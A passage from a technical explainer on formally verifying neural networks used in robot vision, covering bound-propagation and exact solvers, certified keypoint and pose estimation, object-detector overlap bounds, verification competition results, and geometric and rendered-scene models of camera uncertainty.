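f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

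The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so f ≥ −0.5. This bound is tighter than the interval bound, but it still does not prove the requirement.

An upper bound on f needs a line below the second ReLU instead. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and in a deep network the choice of slopes can tighten the final bound considerably. The tool α,β-CROWN optimises its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method similar to the one developers use to train networks. The calculation consists of matrix operations, which run well on graphics processors.

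Other tools describe the possible values as a geometric set. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, the input to the unstable ReLU is 0.5a − 0.5b. Its output lies within 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.25 + 0.25e, where the new coefficient e represents the uncertainty that the ReLU adds. The result is

f = 0.75 + 0.25a + 0.75b − 0.25e

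and its smallest value is again −0.5. The coefficients a and b appear in every intermediate value, so the zonotope preserves the link between them that intervals lose.

### Exact encodings

A mixed-integer program describes each unstable ReLU exactly, with the help of a variable that can only be 0 or 1. For the ReLU above, with output y and binary variable a, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ a, y ≤ z + 1 − a

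If a = 1, the constraints force y = z and allow only z ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force y = 0 and allow only z ≤ 0. The solver then minimises f subject to these constraints and finds the true minimum, 0.

Such solvers usually begin by letting the binary variable a take fractional values. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2y ≤ z + 1, which is the line from the linear relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the same bound of −0.5 and improves it by fixing a to 0 or 1.

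A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver tries to derive a contradiction from the assumption that a counterexample exists, meaning that f < −0.25 for some pair of inputs between 0 and 1. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then f = 2x₂, and if x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then f = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, which contradicts the assumption, so no counterexample exists. In a larger network, the solver can use each contradiction to narrow the search. NeuralSAT, a verifier built in this way, records which combination of ReLU choices failed and excludes it from the rest of the search.

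Exact methods find the answer if they finish, but a network with 1,000 unstable ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) combinations of active and inactive states. *Perception with Guarantees* notes that verifying certain properties of a network's output is NP-hard, so no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case. Mixed-integer programming is therefore mainly useful for smaller networks, and α,β-CROWN uses it only for those, after computing tight bounds for the inner layers.

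### Splitting only where the bound is too loose

Branch-and-bound combines bounds that are fast to compute with the exactness of case splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set and stops if that bound proves the requirement. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, and splits again only the cases that remain undecided.

In the example, one split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough to prove the requirement f ≥ −0.25. Neither half contains an unstable ReLU, so the linear bounds are exact and both equal 0. Without the split, the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement.

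A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of x₁ improves the relaxed bound only to −0.33. Cutting one of the halves again at x₂ = 0.5 raises the bound to −0.25, which is just enough to prove the requirement. Splitting the ReLU gives the exact minimum in one step, but no finite number of input cuts does, because a square of side s at the origin always has a relaxed bound of −s/2.

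Input splitting also scales badly with the number of pixels. Halving the range of each of the 1,764 values in the aerial tracker's detection window would create 2¹⁷⁶⁴ cases. Input splitting suits perturbations with only a few parameters, such as a change in brightness. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

### Unknown is not violated

A sound verifier can report a requirement as proved, violated or unknown. With linear relaxation alone, the result for f ≥ −0.25 is unknown. The relaxed lower bound reaches its minimum, −0.5, where both inputs are 0, but the real network outputs f = 0 there, so this point is not a counterexample. The bound is lower than the real output because the relaxation allows the unstable ReLU to output 0.5 when its input is 0.

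If the requirement were f ≥ 0.1, the relaxation would give the same bound at the same point, but the point would be a genuine counterexample because the real output of 0 violates the requirement. We cannot tell the two situations apart from the bound alone.

The competition's rules enforce this distinction. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. An engineer who gets an unknown has reason to allow more computing time or try a tighter method, whereas a violation means that the network or the requirement has to change.

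### From keypoints to a pose

In many robots, the network locates known landmarks, called keypoints, in the image rather than outputting the robot's position directly. A geometric solver then calculates the camera's pose from the keypoints. Given the landmarks' positions on the real object, it searches for the pose from which they would appear at the detected pixels. This is the Perspective-n-Point problem.

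The pose tolerance is in metres and degrees, but the network outputs keypoint positions in pixels. The solver that computes the pose from the keypoints is an iterative optimisation, which ordinary network verifiers cannot process. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses a sensitivity analysis to calculate how much a small error in each keypoint moves the pose, then converts the pose tolerance into limits on the keypoint errors that an ordinary verifier can check.

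In a simplified example, a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels looks straight at a sign 2 metres wide and 20 metres away, so the sign appears 500 × 2/20 = 50 pixels wide. A network marks the sign's left and right edges as two keypoints, and the software divides 1,000 (500 × 2) by the width between them to get the distance. Near a width of 50 pixels, an error of one pixel changes the distance by about 0.4 metres, so a distance tolerance of 1 metre converts to a width tolerance of about 2.5 pixels.

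If both marks shift by 4 pixels in the same direction, the width does not change and the distance remains correct. The sign only appears to move sideways, by 4 × 20/500 = 0.16 metres. This error is within a sideways tolerance of 0.2 metres.

If each mark has a separate limit, it may move by at most 1.25 pixels, because the width error must stay within 2.5 pixels even when both marks are at their limits. In this example, those limits cover only an eighth of the acceptable combinations of errors. The 2024 method checks each keypoint separately, so it can fail to certify a network that is well within the pose tolerance.

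In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify all keypoints together. For each keypoint, their network outputs a heatmap, an image whose brightest pixel marks the keypoint's predicted location. The verifier computes a zonotope containing every set of heatmaps that perturbed versions of an input image can produce. It then uses a mixed-integer program to search the zonotope for heatmaps whose brightest pixels give a forbidden combination of keypoint errors. If none exist, the network is robust for that image.

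If the program finds such heatmaps, the answer is unknown, because the zonotope also contains heatmaps that no image in the set produces. Luo and Liu call such a solution a counterexample in their abstract, but they correctly classify it as unknown in their method section.

Without simplification, the program needs about 94,000 binary variables for 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 pixels, one for each pixel that might be the brightest in its heatmap. The verifier can drop pixels that cannot be the brightest. For example, it can drop a distant pixel whose brightness never exceeds 0.6 if the correct pixel's brightness never falls below 0.7. Dropping such pixels reduces the average number of binary variables to about 50 when the disturbance does not touch the landmark object, and to between roughly 800 and 2,000 when it does.

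### What the keypoint proofs cover

Luo and Liu tested their method on estimating the pose of a parked aeroplane relative to a camera. The network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and takes colour images of 64 × 64 pixels. Luo and Liu pasted people and vehicles into 200 images. Each perturbation set contains the original image, one to four of its altered versions, and every weighted average of these images. The table gives the share of images that pass with one added object, counting only those whose keypoints were acceptable before the object was added.

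| Pose tolerance (each angle; position along the three axes) | Object location | Passed 100 random tests | Proved jointly | Proved separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | Beside the aeroplane | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | Beside the aeroplane | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | Beside the aeroplane | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | Beside the aeroplane | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |
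| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | Overlapping it | 100% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | Overlapping it | 76.3% | 6.2% | 0% |

Joint verification clearly improves on separate checks, but at the strictest tolerance it is still unknown whether most of the images beside the aeroplane are robust. The proofs show that at least 10.3% are. Random tests give only an upper limit, 88.7%, because they may miss a bad image.

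The percentages for the strictest tolerance also exclude images that did not meet it before perturbation. Only 97 of the 200 original images met it, so 10 proofs amount to 5% of all the images. The low resolution of the network's input may be one reason the others failed. The original photographs are 1,920 pixels wide, and each input pixel spans about 30 of those pixels.

Proving the bounds is harder when more objects overlap the aeroplane. With four overlapping objects and the loosest tolerance, the joint method proves 51.6% of cases, down from 95.4% with one. With four objects beside the aeroplane, it still proves 97.0%. Luo and Liu conclude that the network relies mainly on the aeroplane and is less sensitive to the background.

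The joint method took an average of 11.8 seconds per image with one object beside the aeroplane and 231 seconds with four objects overlapping it, both at the loosest tolerance on a server with eight graphics processors. At the strictest tolerance, the one-object time fell to 9.1 seconds, because finding a forbidden combination is easier than proving that there is none. For the same one-object case, the time for separate checks rose from 7.6 to 26.4 seconds, because a stricter tolerance leaves that method with more output categories to distinguish.

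These perturbation sets are narrow. A weighted average of an image without a person and an image with one contains a semi-transparent person. Averaging two images with the person in different places produces two faint people rather than one person halfway between, so the sets do not cover a person walking across the scene. Each set also has at most four free parameters, which makes it much easier to verify than independent noise on all 12,288 input values. Luo and Liu found similar rates for changes in brightness and contrast, but the brightness changes were only one or two grey levels and the contrast changes at most 1%.

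The proof also covers the keypoints but not the pose. Luo and Liu prove that their verifier is sound for the keypoint limits, but they derive those limits from the pose tolerance by a linear approximation. In the sign example, the approximation allows the measured width to fall from 50 to 47.5 pixels. The calculated distance is then 1,000/47.5 = 21.05 metres, and the error of 1.05 metres exceeds the 1-metre tolerance. A guarantee for the pose would need either a margin for the approximation error or a proof that includes the solver.

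On the other hand, their property compares the detected keypoints with the labelled true positions rather than with the network's output for the original image, so a network that is consistently wrong cannot satisfy it. But the property only applies to images with known keypoints, which a robot does not have while moving.

### Bounding a detector's boxes

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. To verify a box's position, the tool bounds its four coordinates and then has to bound the intersection over union, the overlap measure that detection tests commonly use.

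*VerifIoU* uses interval propagation to bound the overlap ratio for a network that finds runways. It compares bounding each operation in the ratio's formula separately with bounding the ratio as a single function. The second approach performed better in the experiments, and a small example shows why.

Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 pixels. The predicted box has the correct top and bottom edges, but its left and right edges may each be off by up to 1 pixel in either direction. The shared area is then between 80 and 100, and the predicted area is between 80 and 120. Computing an interval for each operation separately puts the combined area between 100 + 80 − 100 = 80 and 100 + 120 − 80 = 140, so the lower bound on the ratio of shared to combined area is 80/140 ≈ 0.57. But the shared area is smallest when both edges move inward, and the combined area is then 100, so the true minimum ratio is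 0.80. The predicted box therefore always meets a required overlap of 0.7, but the separate intervals are too loose to prove it.

Moving one edge of the predicted box away from the corresponding true edge, in either direction, never increases the overlap ratio. The worst box therefore has each of its four coordinates at one end of its range, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 candidates. *Detection as Regression* (2020) calculates the ratio for all 16 and takes the smallest. It obtains the coordinate bounds by randomised smoothing, a statistical method, but the same calculation works with bounds from a formal verifier.

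This is enough for a network that outputs one box. Most detectors output many overlapping boxes for the same object. The software usually starts by dropping every box whose confidence score is below a minimum. Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) describes this step, which finds boxes that overlap by more than a threshold and discards those with the same class and a lower score.

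Small changes in the scores can make non-maximum suppression return different lists of boxes. Suppose box A has a score between 0.80 and 0.90 under the allowed perturbations, and box B a score between 0.70 and 0.85. Either may rank first. If their overlap lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, both may be kept. A sound verifier has to allow for A alone, B alone and both together. With hundreds of boxes, the number of possible lists can grow very quickly.

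For some requirements, the verifier can avoid this enumeration by proving that one particular box on the tracked car always has a sufficient score. Non-maximum suppression can discard this box only in favour of a higher-scoring box of the same class that overlaps it enough, so a detection near the car always remains, although its position may change. As before, a 10 × 10 pixel box can shift sideways by just over 3 pixels at an overlap of 0.5. If the boxes differ in size, their centres may be further apart. The tolerance for the filter's measurement must include this additional shift.

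The same step can also remove the detection of a real object. If two cars are so close that their boxes overlap by more than the threshold, the step discards the box with the lower score. If the tracker needs separate detections of both cars, a proof about the raw boxes must therefore also cover the neighbouring car's boxes.

*VerifIoU* leaves non-maximum suppression and YOLO detectors to future work. It also leaves open how far from the runway the detection should be stable and which overlap threshold a landing system needs.

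The 2025 competition included a simplified YOLO network, whose designers replaced the original's main image-processing part with a much smaller one. It takes colour images of 52 × 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, 845 boxes in total. At least one box must still predict the same object with sufficient confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 cases, NeuralSAT for 52 and PyRAT for 40.

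For a vehicle tracker, this requirement rules out a missed detection at the network's raw output, but it does not limit the position error or exclude false detections elsewhere in the image. The result is still useful because the only attack considered in the tracker study by Huang and colleagues causes missed detections.

### The size of network within reach

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on branch-and-bound combined with linear bounds computed on GPUs.

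Verification has become much faster on an older test set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. In the original study, checking some properties took days, and other checks never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

The image networks are much larger. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

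| Network or image collection | Parameters | Input values | Cases | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 object classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 object classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| MetaRoom, 20 indoor object classes | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
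| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every case for the largest network but left more than a third undecided for the smallest ones. The VGG16 cases include some in which only a single pixel may change. The vision transformers allow every input value to change by one grey level, and they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. (Transformers process an image as a set of patches and calculate how strongly each patch should influence the others.)

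How the cases were chosen also affects the percentages. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tests, and removed images for which a basic version of linear relaxation could already prove robustness. For the transformers, it also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. The remaining cases are therefore harder than a random sample. Each of these cases had a time limit of 100 seconds, so some of the unknown answers might become proofs with more time.

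MetaRoom's perturbations represent camera movement, so it looks closest to robotics. But the examples in its description are movements of 0.01 millimetres and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, which are far smaller than the vibration of a moving robot.

Some of the reported successes are also weaker than proofs. The tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases as proved, almost twice as many as α,β-CROWN. Nineteen of those answers were wrong when the organisers accepted counterexamples with a numerical tolerance of one millionth. NNV's developers say the tool also uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees for large networks. Its count of 71 out of 72 on the YOLO network may depend on the same method.

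Another benchmark tests the verifiers themselves with 50 false requirements whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT declared 12 of the false requirements proved, and CORA declared 18 proved. Kaulen and colleagues regard such answers as likely signs of a bug. An engineer who needs a dependable proof should therefore run more than one verifier. Newer rankings may already differ, since *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the competition's next edition for July 2026.

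The aerial tracker's window classifier has 1,764 input values, fewer than any network in the table. Proving a lower limit on the size of a successful attack therefore seems feasible, although the classifier's architecture also matters. For each detection, an engineer could run the verifier for changes of up to one grey level, then raise that limit until the proof fails. If the proof succeeds for 2 levels and an attack succeeds at 5, the smallest successful attack needs a change of more than 2 levels and at most 5.

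The tracker analysis could then use the proven limits. In the earlier example, attacks suppressed the three detections in the gate with changes of sizes 3, 2 and 5, so emptying the gate took a total of 10. If a verifier proved that changes up to sizes 2, 1 and 3, measured in the same norm, cannot suppress them, emptying the gate would be guaranteed to take a total of at least 6. Testing five sizes for three detections in each of 20 frames takes 300 queries, or about eight hours at 100 seconds per query. That is too slow for a moving robot but reasonable for a check before deployment.

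## Proving bounds when the camera or the scene moves

A pixel-norm ball becomes useless as a perturbation set when a sharp edge moves by even one pixel, as in the aerial tracker's window. With a focal length of 533 pixels, turning the camera by only 0.11 degrees moves a distant scene sideways by that much. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also treats pixel-norm bounds as far too loose for changes of camera angle.

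A camera's pose has only six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so researchers define the uncertainty over poses instead of pixels. They then use a model of image formation, which computes an image from a pose, to bound all the images that a set of poses can produce. The model may come from geometry, photographs of the scene or a trained network, and the proof applies to the real camera only to the extent that the model is accurate.

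### From a pose to an image

*Perception with Guarantees* uses flat targets of known shape, such as runway markings or a road sign, and describes each target as a set of convex polygons. Its input images come from an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness. Each pixel in these images is either on or off.

The method treats the camera as a pinhole, meaning that all light passes through a single point. For a corner V of the target, the projection is

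v = K (R V + T)

The matrix R rotates the corner according to the three angles, T adds the position, and K contains the focal length and the image centre. Dividing the first two entries of v by the third, which is the distance ahead of the camera, gives the pixel coordinates. Without rotation, the horizontal coordinate relative to the image centre is

u = f X / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, X the sideways distance and Z the distance ahead. With f = 500, a corner 1 metre to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 25 pixels right of the centre. Once the software has projected all the corners, it turns on every pixel that one of the polygons touches.

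### Enclosing the images of many poses

Suppose the distance in this example is uncertain and lies between 18 and 22 metres. We can write it as Z = 20 + 2a, where a is between −1 and 1. The corner's position is then

u = 25 − 2.5a + e

where e lies between 0 and 0.28 pixels and makes up for replacing the curve 500/Z with a straight line. This is the same construction as the zonotopes that verifiers use for networks, with e in the role of the uncertainty that a ReLU adds.

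Rotations need the same treatment, because R contains sines and cosines. For an angle θ between 30 and 90 degrees, *Perception with Guarantees* replaces sin θ with 0.4851θ + 0.2981 (θ in radians) and allows an error of up to 0.0602 either way. R also contains products of sines and cosines of different angles, so the method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can include both coefficients and their products.

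When the pose is uncertain, each corner of the target could appear anywhere in a small region of the image. The software encloses the corner regions of each polygon in a larger polygon and turns on every pixel that the larger polygon touches. In the resulting outer image, every pixel that would be on for at least one pose in the set is on.

### Working back from an image to the pose

A robot must instead work out the pose from an image. Before the robot moves, the software divides the range of possible poses into six-dimensional boxes and computes an outer image for each. If the straight-line approximation is too poor for a box, the software splits the box and repeats the computation on the smaller boxes.

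When an image arrives, the software discards every box that could not have produced it. A box is impossible if the image has a lit pixel where the outer image is dark, or if no pixel is lit in a region that must contain a corner. The first test, as printed in the paper, does not allow for noise, so one stray lit pixel would make it discard the correct box. An implementation therefore has to tolerate as many stray pixels as the noise limit permits.

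The software then shrinks the remaining boxes. Suppose the image shows the corner from the example in the pixel that spans 24 to 25 pixels from the centre. Then

24 ≤ 25 − 2.5a + e ≤ 25

Since e is between 0 and 0.28, a must be between 0 and 0.51, and the distance must be between 20 and 21.02 metres. The exact range is 20 to 20.83 metres. The calculated range is slightly too wide but contains the exact one, as soundness requires.

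If the camera's sideways position is also unknown, one corner is not enough to determine the camera's position. A corner that appears 25 pixels right of the centre could be 20 metres from a camera directly in front of the sign, or 18 metres from a camera 10 centimetres further right. The sign's left corner distinguishes the two cases, because it would appear 25 pixels left of the centre in the first and 31 in the second. Each corner restricts the same six coefficients, so the software can impose all the restrictions together. The certified estimate is whatever remains of all the boxes after these restrictions, and it must contain the true pose if the assumptions hold.

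A corner may lie in any of several nearby lit pixels, and the software initially keeps them all as candidates. For corners that are separated from the rest of the target, it can exclude pixels that are not on the boundary of the lit area. In noise-free images, it can exclude more by checking which positions are consistent with a straight edge. *Perception with Guarantees* leaves more elaborate ways of excluding pixels to future work to keep the online calculation short.

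### A simulated landing and a real sign

In the simulated landing, the camera had 200 × 200 pixels. The software had to recover 100 randomly chosen poses from three kinds of runway marking. The table gives averages, with volumes as percentages of the full range of poses.

| Marking | Precomputation | Boxes at the start | Boxes after filtering | Volume after filtering | Final volume | Online time |
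|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number "30" | 1.86 h | 5,979 | 42 | 1.29% | 0.16% | 2.81 s |
| Letter "R" | 0.53 h | 3,966 | 29 | 4.28% | 0.30% | 2.10 s |
| Stripes | 0.17 h | 1,405 | 31 | 4.82% | 0.64% | 2.10 s |

Every certified set contained the true pose. For the number "30", filtering took 0.23 seconds and shrinking the boxes took the rest of the online time. The final volumes vary widely. For the same marking, the standard deviation is 0.41 percentage points, more than twice the mean. One reason is that the markings look much the same from many distant poses.

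The real-world test used 138 images of a slow-vehicle sign, taken with an event camera of 640 × 480 pixels. A motion capture system measured the true poses. The noise limit was 3,072 wrong pixels per image, or 1% of the pixels. On the raw images, the method took 3.39 seconds on average and left 5.54% of the volume. After basic denoising, it took 2.14 seconds and left 1.17%. The method enclosed the true pose in every image.

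The bounds are less precise than these percentages suggest, because the percentages measure volume in six dimensions. The search range in the real test was 1 metre wide along each position axis. A box with 5.54% of the volume and the same proportions as the search range would still be 62 centimetres wide along each of those axes, and one with 1.17% would be 48 centimetres wide. The actual sets are probably narrow in some directions and long in others. An engineer with a tolerance in metres needs to know the set's extent rather than its volume.

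Speed is also a limit for now. Localising the camera took more than two seconds on average in each of the two main tests, although the paper's conclusion gives the time as just over a second. The average fell to 1.47 seconds only in a separate simulation with images of 100 × 100 pixels. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers about 150 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the certified pose would be well out of date by the time the software computed it. The program ran in MATLAB on an ordinary processor, and a faster language and a graphics processor should help considerably.

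### What the geometric guarantee assumes

The target must be visible and its shape must be known, though the method can include a stated uncertainty in the target's dimensions or the camera's parameters. It cannot detect that someone has replaced the target. For example, a copy of a sign at 80% of its proper size, 16 metres away, produces the same image as the original at 20 metres, and the certified set would then be wrong without warning.

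*Perception with Guarantees* assumes that noise can turn on pixels outside the target and turn off pixels inside it, but cannot erase the target's edges. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that event cameras are sensitive to edges. The assumption matters more after denoising, because a filter that removes isolated specks could also remove a thin piece of a distant sign's edge. The improvement from 5.54% to 1.17% therefore depends on the denoiser preserving those edges, which nobody verified.

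The 1% limit is an empirical choice. Rain or a badly adjusted sensor could produce more wrong pixels than the 138 images had, and the proof does not cover images that exceed the limit. The successes in the real test mainly show that this camera behaved as assumed in that room. If the images were independent, 138 successes in 138 images would not by themselves rule out a failure rate of 2%.

The method also assumes that the target is the only object in the image, which is rare outside a laboratory. It computes the pose by geometry, without a trained network, although it borrows its set calculations from neural network verification. A robot that already locates itself with a neural network therefore gains an independent estimate from this method, but no guarantee for the network.

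### Training a network against a geometric model

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* starts from the same kind of target and camera but does produce a network with an error bound. Its renderer is built like a network, with weights derived from the geometry instead of from training. To decide whether a pixel is inside a polygon, the renderer computes one number per edge, whose sign depends on which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which happens exactly when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum. ReLUs can compute these absolute values, since |c| = ReLU(c) + ReLU(−c).

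The renderer supplies training images for a second network, which learns to recover the pose. The developers then test this network at every point of a regular grid of poses and extend the result to the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants: L₁ limits how quickly the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how quickly the network's output changes with the image. The bound also includes δ, the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image, because no network can distinguish such poses.

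For the slow-vehicle sign, the grid has 1.58 million poses, spaced 50 millimetres and 5 degrees apart. The largest position error on the grid is 375.4 millimetres and L₂ is 0.1651. With δ = 0 and L₁ = 1, the bound on the position error is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 = 433.7 millimetres. The bound on the orientation error is 21.8 degrees. For a set of runway markings scaled down to 30 centimetres, the bounds are 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees.

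The certified error bound for the runway markings is larger than the greatest error a fixed guess could make. The camera was always between 1.2 and 4 metres from the markings and at most 0.6 metres off-centre in each of the other two directions. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of that region would never be wrong by more than 1,637 millimetres or 20 degrees. The network is usually far more accurate, with a median error of 128 millimetres, but someone who can rely only on the certified bound learns nothing from it.

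The sign's bound is more informative, though still large for a camera at most 1.5 metres away. Nearly all of it comes from measured error rather than from the allowance for gaps between grid points, so better training would tighten it more than a finer grid would.

Two of the formula's inputs are also weaker than a proof requires. One is the value δ = 0, which comes from checking that no two poses on the grid produce identical images. Some poses between grid points must produce identical images, because a movement much smaller than a pixel often leaves a black-and-white image unchanged. A proof needs an upper bound on δ over the continuous range of poses.

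The value L₁ = 1 is more doubtful. The renderer switches pixels on and off, so an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel, and no finite number limits how quickly the image changes. The value also seems too small at the scale of the grid. By a rough calculation, moving the sign 50 millimetres sideways at a distance of 1 metre flips about 10,000 pixels in a 640 × 480 image, which changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 100, but L₁ = 1 allows only 50. The effect on the final figure may be small, since 100 × 0.1651 is 17 millimetres and the published sum already includes 8. But proving the 434-millimetre figure would still require a bound on the number of pixels that can flip between grid poses.

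The paper's extension to scenes with other objects relies more heavily on the same assumption. It divides the range of poses into cells. For each cell, it masks out the parts of the image that the target could not reach and checks whether the rest matches a rendered image. The proof that this check never misses the target requires a grid so fine that the true pose and its nearest grid pose always produce identical images. No grid is fine enough to ensure this, because an edge can cross a pixel boundary between any two grid points.

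The practical results are better than these objections might suggest. The network returned an estimate for all 20,000 test images of the sign, with a largest orientation error of 11.5 degrees. A standard geometric solver, combined with a procedure for rejecting bad matches, had a median position error of 3.7 millimetres against the network's 57.3, but it failed on 16% of the images and its orientation error reached 66 degrees. The network also handles 27 cells in about 4 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while *Perception with Guarantees* needs two to three seconds for an image. Noise adds L₂ times the square root of the number of wrong pixels to the bound. For the sign, 3,072 wrong pixels would add only 9 millimetres.

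### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Most scenes contain more than a single flat target. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the images of scenes reconstructed from photographs. Each reconstruction is a Gaussian splat, a collection of soft, coloured 3D blobs that often number in the hundreds of thousands. To render an image, a program projects the blobs onto the image plane, computes each blob's opacity at each pixel, and blends their colours from front to back.

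Most of these operations are easy to bound with straight lines, but sorting the blobs by distance is not. If the camera's position is uncertain, two blobs may swap places. A verifier that allows for every possible order can count the same blob several times, and the upper bound on the pixel's colour drifts towards white. Li and colleagues avoid sorting altogether. The pixel's colour is

Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ [j is in front of i])

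where aᵢ is the opacity of blob i at the pixel, cᵢ its colour, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For a fixed camera, this gives the same colour as sorting. For a set of camera positions, it gives tighter bounds, since each blob appears in the sum only once. In a test scene with three blobs, the upper bound on the red value of one pixel fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value among sampled positions was 0.574.

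Larger scenes are harder to bound. The table shows the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on a pixel's colour. A gap of 0 means the colour is known exactly, and a gap of 1.73 means it could be anything from black to white. The sampled gap comes from rendering randomly chosen poses and is a lower limit on the true gap.

| Scene | Largest camera movement | Image size | Time | Average gap, proved | Average gap, sampled |
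|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 10 cm | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 radians (5.7°) in one angle | 80 × 80 | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Airport | 0.001 radians (0.06°) in one angle | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

For the airport, the proved gap is 20 times the sampled gap, even though the camera turns by less than a tenth of a degree. A network verifier that starts from these bounds would have to cover many images that the scene cannot produce, and would probably report most robustness properties as unknown. Splitting the range of poses into smaller parts reduces the gap but takes longer. For a scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

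Li and colleagues prove that their bounds contain every image the standard splat renderer would produce for the given cameras and scenes. The guarantee therefore depends on the reconstruction, so if the photographs show a dry, empty runway, the bounds do not cover puddles or a parked vehicle. The method can accept a set of scenes, which would let an engineer vary the positions and colours of some blobs, but somebody has to decide which blobs to vary and by how much.

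### Objects that move separately

A moving camera changes the whole image in a coordinated way, while a car driving through the scene changes only part of it. Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into objects and give each its own geometric transformation, such as a shift or a rotation, with parameters that depend on the state of the system. In one of their examples, a robot arm with two links, the image of the first link rotates with the first joint. The image of the second link rotates with the second joint and shifts with the end of the first link.

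An existing tool computes linear bounds for each pixel of each object as a function of the transformation's parameters. The method then combines the objects by alpha blending, a standard way of layering images. For one object in front of a background,

pixel = (1 − α) × background + α × object

where α is the share of the pixel that the object covers. Suppose the background has brightness 0.2, the object has brightness 0.8, and α lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The pixel's brightness is 0.2 + 0.6α, so it lies between 0.35 and 0.65. A verifier that bounded the two products separately would get 0.25 to 0.75, since it would let α take different values in the two places. Linear bounds keep much of this connection.

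Ordinary bound propagation then carries the pixel bounds through a trained network. Unlike the geometric pose estimate, this certifies a network that already exists. The networks in the experiments turn images directly into control commands, so Estornell and colleagues also propagate the bounds through the equations of motion. This gives a set of possible next states, which becomes the input for the next step.

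The tests covered three standard simulated control tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a two-link arm. For colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the images alone took 4.3, 17.3 and 26.2 seconds respectively. The bounds on the state were useful for several steps but became looser with time, especially for the second link of the arm. They were also looser for larger images. Each image size had its own trained network, so the cause could be the images or the behaviour each network learned.

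The proof needs an exact rule for drawing every object and an exact model of how the system moves, both of which exist in a simulator. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that applying the result to a real robot would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. A flat, rotating picture of a link also has no shadows and no hidden sides that come into view, which is acceptable for these simple simulations but not for most street scenes.

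The method can represent aerial video more accurately, because a car seen from directly above looks much like a flat patch that slides and turns. The approach could also cover errors in the vehicle tracker's frame alignment, which a check on finished windows leaves out. An engineer could treat the ground as one object and let each of the three earlier frames shift slightly in two directions, which takes six parameters. Letting the car's position vary in all four frames adds eight. A verifier can handle 14 parameters much better than independent changes to 1,764 pixel values, although the model would still leave out shadows, trees and changes in the light.

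### Learned image generators

A third way to obtain a camera model is to train one. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, learns to produce images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the generator can turn a low-dimensional state into a plausible image. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the state might be its distance from the centreline and its heading. A few extra inputs could represent everything else that varies, such as lighting and ground texture.

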